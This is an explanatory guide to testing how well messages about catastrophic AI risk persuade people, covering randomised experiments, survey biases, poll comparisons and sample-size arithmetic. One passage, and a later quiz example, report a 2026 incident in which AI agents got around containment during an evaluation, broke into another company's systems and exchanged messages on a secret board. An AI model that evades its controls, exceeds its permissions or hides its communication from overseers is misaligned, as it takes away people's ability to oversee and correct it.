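# Measuring the effectiveness of AI risk communication

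## What it means for a message about AI risk to work

AI risk communication is the attempt to persuade people that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe as severe as human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Measuring its effectiveness means finding out whether a message (such as a video, essay, speech or conversation) changes what its audience thinks or does, by how much, and for how long.

Many kinds of people and organisations try to persuade others about AI risk. Campaign organisations buy advertisements, collect signatures and hold protests. Institutes publish reports and polls. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), for example, reports a survey of 2,000 American adults carried out for the institute, a campaigning non-profit. Authors write books, and researchers write essays and sign open letters. By the autumn of 2026, even leaders of the companies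 that build the most capable models were calling for a slowdown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. The audiences include members of the public, who vote and occasionally complain to their representatives; AI researchers, who decide what to build and for whom; and lawmakers and their staff, who write the rules.

Everyone trying to persuade people about AI risk has limited money and attention, so they need to know what works. A filmmaker may have to decide whether to open with extinction or lost jobs, and whether a scientist or a worried parent would be the better narrator. A funder may have to choose between a group that reaches a million people for ten seconds and one that reaches ten thousand for an hour. People in the field hold firm and conflicting views on such questions, which is a good reason to run tests. However, a test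 can only establish whether a message persuades, not whether it is true, since false messages can persuade people and true ones can fail to.

### The missing comparison

Suppose a campaign shows a three-minute video about AI risk to 1,000 people, then asks them whether AI worries them, and 60% say yes. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) To tell whether the video worked, the campaign also needs to know how many of these people would have said yes without it. If 50% would have, the video raised the worried share by 10 percentage points. If 60% would have, it had no effect on that share. If 65% would have, the video made people less worried, which is presumably the opposite of what the campaign wanted.

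The campaign wants to know the *treatment effect*, which is the difference between what people think or do after a message and what they would have thought or done without it. For a single viewer, let Y₁ be her answer after the video and Y₀ the answer she would have given had she never seen it. The effect on her is Y₁ − Y₀. Nobody can observe both answers, because she either saw the video or she didn't. The average effect over many people is easier to estimate, because a second group who didn't see the video can be used to estimate the average Y₀.

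That second group is the *control group*, the people whom the researcher randomly assigns to see no message, or an unrelated one, for comparison. Say the campaign recruits 2,000 people and randomly assigns 1,000 to watch the AI video and 1,000 to watch a three-minute gardening video. Afterwards, 60% of those who saw the AI video and 57% of the control group say that AI worries them. The estimated treatment effect is 60 − 57 = 3 *percentage points*, the unit for a difference between two percentages. Calling this "3%" would be wrong, because going from 57 to 60 is a rise of about 5% in the number of worried people. A press release could truthfully report that larger figure.

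The shuffling, or *random assignment*, means that only chance decides who sees the video, so the two groups are similar on average in age, politics, temperament and everything else, including things nobody thought to ask about. Without it, the people who see a message usually differ already from those who don't. For example, Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears, which interviewed 1,221 adults in April 2026, asked about the danger that AI will harm the political process. The Greek site Gazzetta.gr reported in *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* that 46% of people who use AI at least weekly were afraid of this, against 55% of those who never use it. If a video circulated mostly among weekly users, a pollster who compared its viewers with people who never use AI would find the viewers about nine points less afraid, and might conclude that the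 video had backfired even if it had changed nobody's mind. In practice, the bias probably makes a video look more persuasive than it is more often than it makes it look less so, because people who click on a film about AI catastrophe tend to worry about it already.

Random assignment leaves one source of error, which is luck. The shuffle may happen to put a few more anxious people in one group. The *standard error* expresses how much this matters: it is the typical distance between an estimate from a sample and the true value, due to chance alone. For a difference between two percentages, with p₁ and n₁ the share and the number of people in the video group and p₀ and n₀ the same for the control group, it is

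SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ ]

In the example this gives √[0.60 × 0.40/1,000 + 0.57 × 0.43/1,000] ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. An estimate lands within two standard errors of the truth about 95% of the time, so the data are consistent with a true effect anywhere from roughly −1 to +7 points. The campaign cannot yet tell whether its video raised worry more than the gardening video did. Halving the standard error would take four times as many people, or 8,000. With that many, the same 3-point difference would have a range of about 1 to 5 points, and the campaign could be fairly confident that the video raised worry at least a little.

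The margin of error reported with polls is about two standard errors. The Future of Life Institute gives a margin of ±2.2 points for its 2,000 interviews, which means a standard error of about 1.1 points. The video test, also with 2,000 people, has a standard error of 2.2 points because each group is only half as large and chance variation in both groups affects the difference between them. An experiment therefore needs many more people than a poll to reach the same precision, and a test the size of an ordinary poll will miss most small effects.

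### From message to result

Worry is only one of the things a message about AI risk might change. Many steps have to happen before the message has any effect in the world, and it can fail at any of them.

First, people have to see the message. A platform may place a video in a million feeds without a million people watching. Survey experiments skip this step because they pay participants to look at the screen. Viewers then have to understand the message, and they may mistake a claim about AI systems that act against everyone's wishes for a claim about bad people with powerful tools. The second idea comes more easily to most Americans. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked which worried them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Someone could watch a film about runaway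 agents and come away more nervous about criminals with chatbots, which would count as a success if the survey asked only about worry in general.

A viewer may understand the argument and still reject it. She may also believe it when the survey ends but forget it within a month, and a researcher who asks all the questions within minutes of the video cannot detect that.

Even if the belief lasts, it has to compete with everything else on her mind. Researchers use the term *salience* for how important people find an issue compared with other issues, as distinct from what they think about it. In the Chapman survey, AI's effect on politics ranked third among Americans' fears at 51.9%, and its effect on the economy ranked seventh at 49.7%. Corrupt government officials ranked first at 61.1%, followed by American involvement in a new world war at 58%. Those are high rankings for AI, since the survey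 had never asked specific questions about it before. However, the ranking is based on how many people fear each thing, and someone afraid of ten things may base their vote on only one of them.

The next step is action, such as a vote, a donation or a call to a lawmaker's office, or, for an AI researcher, a change of project or employer. Concern alone does not lead to action. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed for the article in the Los Angeles Times, expects self-driving trucks to threaten his job and brought up the *Terminator* films without prompting from any campaign, but he also said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." To get a listener like him to act, a campaign would need to tell him about something he could do, since more fear would hardly help.

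Last, a decision-maker has to feel the pressure and respond. In the same poll, 67% of American adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, yet he continued to resist a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage. About 4 in 10 trusted neither party on the issue. A politician can see from these figures that voters are unhappy, but has little reason to think they would switch parties over AI.

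Public opinion about AI can influence votes and candidates' positions, as opposition to data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs, did in 2026. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by a team of survey researchers, reports that voters in November approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting the construction of such centres. Many Republican candidates had distanced themselves from unrestricted building as election day approached. The team's August survey of 1,000 adults suggests why people were opposed. Asked to explain their objections in their own words, 28% of respondents named environmental damage, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. The election results don't show how much any campaign's message contributed, because nobody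 randomly assigned voters to hear one.

Losses at each step multiply. Suppose the invented video does have the full 3-point effect. A platform puts it in a million feeds, and 100,000 people watch to the end, of whom 3,000 become worried who otherwise would not have. If half of those are still worried after a month, 1,500 remain. If one in a hundred of them writes to a member of Congress, that makes 15 letters. Spread over the 435 districts of the House of Representatives, the letters would go unnoticed, though a single office that received all 15 in one week might notice. This arithmetic is too simple, because people talk to one another, journalists pick things up, and one committee chair who watches the video could matter more than all the letters. But it shows why a campaign can report a million views and a real treatment effect without having changed any law. It also suggests that doubling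 the share of persuaded people who act is worth as much as doubling the audience, and may well cost less.

### How worried people already are

By late 2026 most Americans were uneasy about AI. In an October poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, reported by the Los Angeles Times, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said "too fast". About 8 in 10 respondents called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In an ABC News and Washington Post poll the same month, summarised in Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026), 57% considered AI bad for society and 42% considered it good. In September, 73% told Quinnipiac University Poll that they were very (38%) or somewhat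 (35%) concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Most voters in the exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) expected AI to do more harm than good, and over half called data centres a major factor in their vote, if not the most important one. The exact figures depend on the wording of the question, but *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys with random samples and finds more negative than positive answers in each.

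Widespread concern about AI makes a campaign's results easy to misread. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of Americans held this view in February of that year. If a group had shown a film to a representative sample of Americans that month and then found that 63% of them said AI was advancing too quickly, the result wouldn't show that the film had changed anyone's mind, because Pew found the same percentage without showing the film.

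Existing agreement also limits how much a message can add. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 91% already thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. A message could raise agreement on the first question by at most nine points. Messages have more room to change opinion when a proposal is more drastic or requires something of the respondent. Only 30% of the same sample wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The main open question in late 2026 is therefore whether messages can change what Americans who are already uneasy about AI support or do, and in what direction.

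People also take messages from events, and researchers later used a July 2026 incident as material for their tests. During internal cybersecurity evaluations that month, OpenAI's models got around the controls that should have kept them off the internet and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the AI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board. OpenAI found no malicious intent and said that the models had acted only to solve the evaluation problem, Fortune (2026) wrote. One of the independent investigators later called the incident "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written for general readers.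 A communicator could use these facts in a message about AI agents escaping, or in a much duller one about software trying to score well on a test.

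## Choosing what to measure and wording the questions

A treatment effect applies to one particular outcome, and the same people can seem alarmed on one outcome and calm on another. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities, an American think tank, asked adults about a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and estimated that 59% of the population agreed with it. In the same survey, about 68% worried "only a little bit" or not at all in their daily lives about AI's effects on themselves or society. An organisation testing a film should decide which of these answers it wants to change before it sees the results, because with enough outcomes, one will usually rise by luck.

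### From awareness to action

Awareness is the easiest outcome to measure. Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) has a typical wording: "How much have you heard or read about AI?" That summer 33% of 11,201 Americans answered "a lot", up from 26% the previous December. The question helps a campaign find out whether it reached anybody, but is nearly useless in a survey experiment, where everyone in the treatment group has just heard something about AI. Awareness also doesn't show what people believe, since someone who has heard a lot about extinction risk may have heard about it from people who dismiss it.

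Asking people for the probability of extinction comes closer to measuring what many campaigners want them to believe, and researchers can compare the answers with expert forecasts. But most people have never estimated this probability before, and their answers depend heavily on how the question is asked.

Questions about concern are easier to answer, and they also measure feeling, which surveys about AI tend to neglect. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what people think about something from how they feel about it and how they act, and reports that the vast majority of survey questions on AI cover only the thinking. But concern comes in degrees, which press releases tend to add together. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) campaigns for caution in AI development and commissions polls to make its case. Its *Poll Shows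 Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023) announced that 76% of voters believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of polls that the research group AI Impacts updated until January 2024, shows that 24% were extremely concerned about such a threat, 19% very concerned and 33% somewhat concerned. These add up to 76%, so AIPI seems to have counted everybody who was at least "somewhat concerned" as believing in the threat.

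Salience shows how concern about AI compares with concern about other issues. In a Fox News poll listed by AI Impacts, 56% of voters were concerned about AI, but it ranked 13th out of 16 issues. AI Impacts concluded from polls in 2023 that fewer than 1% of Americans considered AI the most important political issue. To measure salience, a survey has to make people choose among issues. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, let people pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, and 55% picked nuclear war. The other options on the list affect the result, a problem that an open question avoids. In a message test, people who have just watched a film about AI are already thinking about AI, so a rise in salience five minutes later may fade within hours.

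Support for a policy is probably the attitude that matters most to a lawmaker, but "support for slowing AI" is vague. AIPI's July 2023 poll put several versions to the same 1,001 voters. According to AI Impacts, 82% said "we should go slowly and deliberately" (after reading brief arguments), 72% wanted to slow down development and deployment, 62% thought it would be good if progress stopped or slowed significantly, and 49% supported a legally enforced pause on advanced research. An advocate could accurately quote the first figure and an opponent the last. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) separates "soft" regulation, such as slowing development, from "strong" regulation, such as bans. A test should go further and name the law, who would have to obey it and what it would cost.

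Another outcome to measure is action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talking directly about existential risk will not build the civil society movement that AI policy needs. Polls showing that people agree with warnings about extinction cannot settle whether this is true, because agreeing takes no effort. Asking people whether they intend to write to Congress is only a little better, because saying yes takes one click and makes them look like good citizens, while writing the letter takes an evening. Stated intentions therefore exceed action, often by a lot. They may still help rank two messages if both inflate intentions equally, but a stirring speech could easily inflate them more than a dry one.

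Researchers can avoid this by offering people a real petition, a letter ready to send or a chance to donate part of the survey payment, and counting who accepts. However, this method needs a large sample. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a message makes an extra 3% of people worried, that one in twenty of those signs a petition, and that 2% of the control group sign anyway. Signing then rises from 2% to 2.15%. The test needs about 72,000 people in each group for that difference to be twice its standard error. Most campaigns cannot afford a sample that large, so they will have to measure attitudes as well, and should treat a null result on action as weak evidence that the message had no effect.

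### How survey answers go wrong

Some people agree with any statement in a survey, perhaps because they are polite or bored, or assume that the researcher knows best. This is called *agreement bias*, and it might help explain why two results on AI Impacts' list differ so much. In 2017, 50% of Morning Consult's respondents agreed that AI is humanity's greatest existential threat. In April 2023, when Rethink Priorities asked people to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a short list, 4% chose AI. The samples and years differ, and "existential threat" may sound milder than extinction, so agreement bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Still, half the public probably didn't firmly believe that AI was the greatest existential threat.

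One can estimate the bias by giving half the sample a statement and the other half its opposite. Let b be the share of people who agree with anything, and p the share of everyone else who sincerely hold the view. If everyone takes a side, then

agreement with the statement = b + (1 − b)p

agreement with its opposite = b + (1 − b)(1 − p)

Some people agree with whatever statement they are shown. Asking about both a statement and its opposite gives an estimate of how many do this, assuming everyone else agrees with exactly one of the two. If 60% agree with the statement and 50% with its opposite, the total is 110%, so 10% are habitual agreers. Leaving them out, 50 of the remaining 90 percentage points agree with the statement, or about 56%. In a randomised test, habitual agreers appear in both groups, so they don't create a false effect. But no message can change their answers, so they make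 a real effect look smaller. With 10% habitual agreers, a 5-point effect on everyone else shows up as 4.5 points. The simplest remedy is to ask people to choose between two opposing views instead of asking whether they agree with one.

A statement can also be so mild that agreeing means little. GovAI's *Increasing consensus AI requires careful management* reports that 91% of Americans agreed in 2023 that AI needs careful management. In a 2018 survey, 83% agreed, and the share did not differ significantly whether the question was about AI, robots or both. Many people were probably agreeing that one should be careful with powerful machines, rather than considering each technology and reaching the same verdict.

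Other answers are opinions made up on the spot. A person who has never thought about licensing AI models will often answer a question about it anyway, relying on clues in the wording. This is most likely when the survey has no "don't know" option. During the Biden presidency, AIPI asked 1,053 people whether AI progress should be "going faster" or "going slower", with no middle option, and 83% chose slower. In the same survey, only 50% agreed that it would be good if progress stopped or slowed significantly, while 17% were not sure. The second proposal is more drastic, which accounts for some of the gap, but the missing options must have made the 83% majority look more settled than it was.

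The Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) tried another remedy, giving 3,610 registered voters background on the technology before asking about proposals to regulate it. This produces better-informed answers, but they no longer represent the general public, most of whom will never read the briefing. In a message test, the briefing would also act as a message, and if both groups read it, the tested message may have less to add.

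Leading questions can shift people's answers, whether or not their writers mean them to. In April 2023, YouGov showed 20,810 Americans a text in favour of a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, then asked whether they supported one, and 69% did. A YouGov follow-up that month with modified questions found 58% support. Rethink Priorities, also polling in April, presented arguments from both sides and found 51% support. The samples differed as well, but the one-sided text probably explains some of the higher support in the first poll.

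Answer options can also lead respondents. In the same survey as the "faster or slower" question, AIPI summarized both sides of a debate over whether regulation should focus on AI's present harms or on greater future dangers. It then asked respondents to choose between "weaker but known threats" and "more dangerous but unknown threats". They favored the second option by 53% to 19%. Few people would choose a threat described as weaker, so this is poor evidence that the public wants to put future catastrophes first.

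AIPI openly says that part of its purpose is to use polls to press lawmakers into action. That does not make its figures false, and YouGov, which carried out the July 2023 poll, is an established company. AI Impacts warns that Rethink Priorities may also have an agenda, and may decide whether to publish a survey after seeing its results. Most polls on this subject come from interested parties, so anyone using one should look for the full questionnaire, including the question order and any unreported questions.

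### One sentence in three polls

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement signed by hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders. Its single sentence said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", as should dealing with other large dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Pollsters soon put this sentence to the public. Rethink Priorities' 59% comes from one such poll and AIPI's 70% from another. YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), a self-published poll, is useful for working out why the two figures differ.

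| | Rethink Priorities | YouGov | AIPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2023 | 2–3 June | 1–5 June | 18–21 July |
| Sample | 2,407 people from Prolific, an opt-in panel, adjusted to match US adults | 2,000 adult citizens from YouGov's opt-in panel | 1,001 voters, surveyed online by YouGov |
| Agreed | 59% | 55% | 70% |
| Disagreed | 26% | 18% | 11% |
| Others | 12% neutral | 27% not sure | 19% neither agreed nor disagreed |

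The 11-point gap is more than five standard errors, too large to be due to chance. The options for undecided people explain some of the differences. YouGov's "not sure" option drew 27% of respondents, many of whom might have leaned one way on Rethink Priorities' scale, which had a neutral point. But among people who took a side, agreement is 69% for Rethink Priorities, 75% for YouGov and 86% for AIPI, so excluding the undecided widens the gap between Rethink Priorities and AIPI.

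AIPI surveyed voters, while the other two surveyed all adults. In YouGov's poll, 61% of Biden voters and 56% of Trump voters agreed, or about 59% of the two groups together, compared with 55% of the full sample. Surveying only voters would therefore add about 4 points, but AIPI's figure is 15 points higher than YouGov's. Judging by a related question, opinion also didn't change much over those weeks. YouGov found 58% support for a six-month pause in April, 56% in June and 58% in late August.

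That leaves a gap of roughly 10 points between two polls carried out by the same company. Context is the most plausible remaining explanation, though it has not been established. AIPI's poll also asked voters whether AI made them feel afraid, whether it could accidentally cause a catastrophe and whether technology executives could be trusted to regulate themselves. If several such questions came first, respondents would have reached the statement already thinking about danger and having agreed several times in a row. YouGov's respondents had first answered questions about schools, jobs and whether AI would be good at writing poetry. Rethink Priorities' survey took about four minutes, had the neutral title "A survey about current attitudes", and randomised the order of the answer options. A pollster could test the effect of context cheaply by putting the statement first for half the sample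 and last for the other half.

Agreement with the sentence has varied even more elsewhere. A survey for the UK government used almost the same words in several countries, and agreement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in a 2024 survey. At Soares's talk at Harvard in March 2026, 93% of the audience members they analysed agreed before he spoke, so agreement could rise by at most seven percentage points.

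When people disagree with a statement, it is also unclear which part they reject. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examines the explanations of 342 people who disagreed. Of these, 36% said that other problems mattered more, often objecting to the statement's comparison with nuclear war, and only 23.4% denied that AI would cause extinction. Someone could therefore want strict laws on AI and still disagree with the statement. The report warns that these explanations may be rationalisations. Even so, a question that asks about both a danger and its rank among other dangers is a poor outcome measure, because a changed answer could reflect a change of mind about either.

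Campaigns that compare one poll with another can mistake a difference between polls for an effect of their work. A group that launched a film in mid-June 2023 could have quoted 59% as the "before" figure and 70% as the "after" figure, and credited the film with an 11-point rise even if nobody had watched it.

### Asking for a probability

In March 2023, the British polling company Public First asked Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction within a hundred years, and the median answer was 1%. Three months later, Rethink Priorities asked about extinction by 2100 and got a median of 15%. The samples and periods differed slightly, but the answer format probably mattered more. Public First offered six options, of which 1% was the third-lowest, while Rethink Priorities asked for a percentage from 0 to 100, where the middle is 50. People with no number in mind take the options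 as a hint about what others think, so an answer near the middle looks normal. The input method, such as a slider or a text box, can also affect the answer.

People also answer in round numbers, and many say 50% when they mean they have no idea. If a film persuades such a viewer that the danger is real but unlikely, her answer may drop from 50% to 10%, and the researcher will record that the film reassured her.

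Both problems come from a lack of practice. People learn what a 30% chance of rain means by living through many such days, but nobody has that kind of experience with extinction, or with the difference between one chance in a hundred and one in ten thousand. Half of Rethink Priorities' respondents put the chance of extinction at about 15% or more, yet most said that AI hardly worried them. People can consistently hold both views, as smokers do, but it seems likelier that many of the percentages did not reflect beliefs that guide behaviour.

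Averages can also mislead. In Rethink Priorities' estimates, the most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people said there was no chance at all, but a minority with very high answers pulled the mean up to 26%. If ten people in a hundred moved from 20% to 90%, the mean would rise by 7 points while the median stayed at 15%. Grouping answers into ranges also distorts changes. Kestin and Soares offered seven ranges and counted each answer as the middle of its range. Someone who goes from 0.1% to 4% is then recorded as unchanged, since both answers fall in the range "under 5%", while someone who goes from 39% to 41% is recorded as moving 20 points. A researcher who needs a probability should use the same format in both groups and report the whole distribution. Most campaigns would do better to leave the question out.

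### Understanding, accuracy and unwanted effects

Advocates usually measure only whether people's views shifted in the desired direction. But a viewer may have changed her mind for a reason the message never gave, so a test should also check what she thinks the message claimed. Some of the Rethink Priorities respondents who disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement misunderstood the risk, writing that AI will always do as its programmers say or that it could do no harm without a body. A campaign whose message addresses such objections can ask viewers directly whether they still hold them.

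Whether beliefs became more *accurate* is harder to measure. Answers about extinction itself can't be scored because nobody knows the true risk, and the estimates from prominent figures that Rethink Priorities quotes range from 2% to over 90%. But many claims in a typical message have known answers, so a test can mix true statements with false ones that sound equally alarming. Accuracy is then the percentage of people who believe the true statements minus the percentage who believe the false ones. Suppose 50% of the control group believe the true statements and 30% believe the false ones, for a score of 20 points. If the percentages are 65% and 50% in the group that saw the film, that group scores 15. The film taught people real facts, but it also made them more likely to believe false alarming claims about AI, which a quiz with only true statements would not have detected.

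Of the unwanted effects, fatalism should trouble campaigners most. A film may convince people both that AI is dangerous and that nothing can stop it. The first belief would count as success on a question about concern, but the second would keep viewers from calling a lawmaker. Distrust can do similar damage. Bullock and colleagues found that Americans who trusted the government more were more likely to favour regulating AI, while those who trusted AI companies more were less likely to. This correlation does not show what would happen if a message changed people's trust, but it gives a campaign reason to check whether a film about incompetent politicians lowers support for the laws the campaign wants passed. A message can also reduce the speaker's credibility, which matters if she wants people to listen to her next year.

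An average can hide a partisan split. If a message raises support for a law by 4 points among Democrats and lowers it by 4 among an equal number of Republicans, the average effect is zero, but the message has made the law a partisan issue. The parties' positions on AI can also change. In AIPI's survey from the Biden years, 76% of Republicans and 43% of Democrats thought it would be good if AI progress stopped or slowed significantly. By October 2026, in the poll for the Associated Press, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say that AI was developing too fast. The questions differ and AIPI's sample was small, but a campaign should not assume it knows which party its message will put off.

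### A model questionnaire

The following six questions suit a short online test of a message about catastrophic risk from AI. Respondents state their party and past vote before the message, so it cannot affect those answers. Both groups then answer the same questions in the same order.

1. "Which of these issues will matter most to you when you next vote? Choose up to three." The list has ten issues, including AI, in random order. This measures salience, and it comes first because every later question draws attention to AI.

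2. "Some people think advanced AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Others think people will keep it under control. Which is closer to your view?" Respondents can say "much closer" or "somewhat closer" to either view, or "don't know", and the two views appear in random order. Two opposing views leave habitual agreers with nothing to agree with, and no one has to invent a percentage.

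3. "Would you support or oppose a law that stops companies from developing more powerful AI systems until independent inspectors have approved their safety plans, even if this delays useful products?" The question names a policy and a cost. It is also drastic enough to leave room for change.

4. "Are these statements true or false, or don't you know?" Two true and two false statements follow, all of them alarming and all related to the message. For a film about the Hugging Face break-in, a true one might be that AI agents got into another company's systems during a test, and a false one that OpenAI found they had meant to do harm. This measures understanding and accuracy together.

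5. "How much could new laws reduce the dangers from AI?" The answers run from "a great deal" to "not at all", with "don't know" and "I don't think AI is dangerous" as separate options, since people who see no danger would otherwise look like fatalists. If the message has a named speaker, a campaign can add a question on how far people trust her.

6. "Would you like to send your representatives a letter about the law in question 3?" Respondents can choose a letter for the law or one against it, edit it, or decline. Offering both letters gives less of a hint about which answer the researcher hopes for. The researcher counts the letters that people send, not the clicks on the link, because many people will open a letter and close it again.

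## Running and analysing a randomised message test

A campaign that has settled its questionnaire can test a message for several thousand dollars. It should choose which outcome to measure, and make most of its other decisions, before the first respondent starts the survey.

### Writing the messages and the plan

A campaign can test finished videos, or short texts that differ in only one respect. It should test finished videos if it needs to choose one to broadcast. But if a video about extinction beats a video about lost jobs, the reason may be the narrator, the music or the length. Two texts that match in everything except the danger they describe remove most of these explanations, so a campaign needs them to learn which argument to use in future advertisements, though they are usually duller than anything it would publish.

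One text per argument is too few, because the quirks of a single text can affect the result. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a label naming AI as the author makes a message less persuasive. It used four messages on four policies, including climate geoengineering and pay for college athletes, and analysed them together. A campaign comparing arguments about extinction with arguments about job losses could likewise write three or four texts on each.

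The campaign then writes a *preregistration*, a dated public document that names the main outcome, the sample size, the rules for excluding people and the calculation. Gallegos and colleagues measured support for the policy, confidence in that view, willingness to share the message and its perceived accuracy, and named support as the main outcome in advance. In the usual 5% test, a message that does nothing still has a 5% chance of producing a "significant" difference on any one outcome. With k unrelated outcomes, the chance of at least one such false alarm is

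1 − 0.95ᵏ

which is 19% for four outcomes and 64% for twenty. People's answers about AI tend to go together, so the real risk is lower than this, but still well above 5%.

When several questions measure much the same thing, such as three questions about regulation, a campaign can average the answers into one score, which also reduces the noise from careless answers. For outcomes that may move in different directions, such as concern and fatalism, it can divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of outcomes. With four outcomes, each would need a p-value below 1.25%. The campaign can also analyse anything else, as long as it reports those findings as ideas for the next test.

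### How large an effect to expect

The smaller the effect, the more people a test needs, and the effects of political advertisements are small. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 on Swayable, a platform for testing advertisements. The experiments covered 617 videos and more than 500,000 respondents. The researchers had the complete archive, so campaigns could not withhold unsuccessful tests. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average advertisement moved voting intention by 2.3 points in 2018, by 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency and by 0.8 points in the presidential race, where voters had presumably already made up their minds about Donald Trump.

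The advertisements' true effects differed little in absolute terms. After allowing for chance, their standard deviation was 1.4 points in 2018, 0.5 in the down-ballot races of 2020 and 0.3 in that year's presidential race. (*Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects the article's text, which gives 1.5 for 2018.) But the average effects were also small, so an advertisement one standard deviation above the average was roughly 50% more persuasive than the average one.

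The most persuasive advertisements were hard to predict. Hewitt and colleagues checked tone, messenger, emotion, new facts and many other features that academics and consultants think matter. Of 39 comparisons across elections, only one gave significant results in the same direction every time: in 2020, "pushier" advertisements had a larger effect on how favourably people saw a candidate, though not on how they meant to vote. This is a reason to test messages about AI instead of deducing the best one from a theory of persuasion, and to distrust a result from 2023 when planning a campaign in 2026.

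Messages about AI may persuade people more than presidential advertisements do, because fewer people have firm views on AI. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale after people read a message. However, the researchers chose little-known policies to make persuasion easier, and they had no control group, since everyone read a message. For an issue as prominent as AI was by late 2026, 3 points is probably an optimistic effect to plan for.

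Effects are much smaller outside surveys, where nobody pays people to watch. For their simulations, Hewitt and colleagues used an earlier estimate that television advertising costs $200 per additional vote, which implies that effects in surveys are about 100 times as large as effects in the field. Kalla and Broockman examined 49 field experiments with real campaigns and found that campaign contact in general elections almost always fails to persuade meaningful numbers of voters. Survey tests are therefore much better for choosing between messages than for forecasting what a campaign will achieve. Even choosing between messages this way assumes that the one that works best in the survey also works best outside it.

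### How many people to ask

*Power* is the chance that a test will detect an effect of a given size, and researchers usually want at least 80%. For a yes-or-no question to which a share p of people say yes, and an effect of size d, each group needs

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect an effect of 3 percentage points around 50%, the campaign needs 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 7.85 / 0.03² ≈ 4,360 people in each group. Because d is squared, small effects are expensive. Detecting 1.2 points would take about 27,000 people per group.

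A test that is too small can miss the effect or, worse, exaggerate it. With 1,000 people in each group, as in the invented video test, the standard error is 2.2 points, so only an estimate of about 4.4 points or more counts as significant. If the message really adds 1.2 points, any significant rise the campaign finds will be at least three and a half times the true effect.

Hewitt and colleagues price testing at $2.50 per respondent, so two groups of 4,360 would cost $21,800. In their simulations, Senate campaigns with media budgets of $500,000 to $5 million did best when they spent roughly 10% to 13% on producing and testing alternative advertisements. A small AI safety group with $20,000 for advertising can't follow the same plan. It would do better to share a test with other groups or use somebody else's results.

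### Asking the main question beforehand

The campaign can cut the cost by adding a *baseline question*, which asks about the main outcome before the message. Much of the variation in people's final answers comes from what they already thought, and the analysis can remove that part. If the answers before and after the message have a correlation of r, the test needs only 1 − r² times as many people. With r = 0.8, this is 4,360 × 0.36 ≈ 1,570 people per group, and the cost falls to about $7,900.

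A correlation of 0.8 is realistic, at least for answers on a scale with several steps. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran six well-known political experiments on 13,163 Americans, with and without a baseline question. In the experiments where each person saw only one message, the baseline typically cut the standard error by about 41%, close to the 40% cut that a correlation of 0.8 would give.

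The traditional objection to a baseline question is that people remember their first answer and stick to it to look consistent, or that the repetition gives away the purpose of the study. In 2021, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston reported in *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* that the baseline does little or no harm. But Jordan and colleagues, with far more respondents, found that it shrank the measured effects by 20% on average, though the data are consistent with about 12% to 28%. The shrinkage was much stronger among people who knew whether their answer had changed, which suggests a wish to be consistent. The researchers asked about this after the message, however, so they warn against drawing strong conclusions from it.

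Even so, the baseline is usually worth having. If it shrinks a 3-point effect to 2.4 points, the test needs about 2,450 people per group, still far fewer than the 4,360 needed without a baseline. The shrinkage hardly matters for ranking messages, because it should affect all of them about equally. A campaign that publishes the effect size should say it is probably an underestimate.

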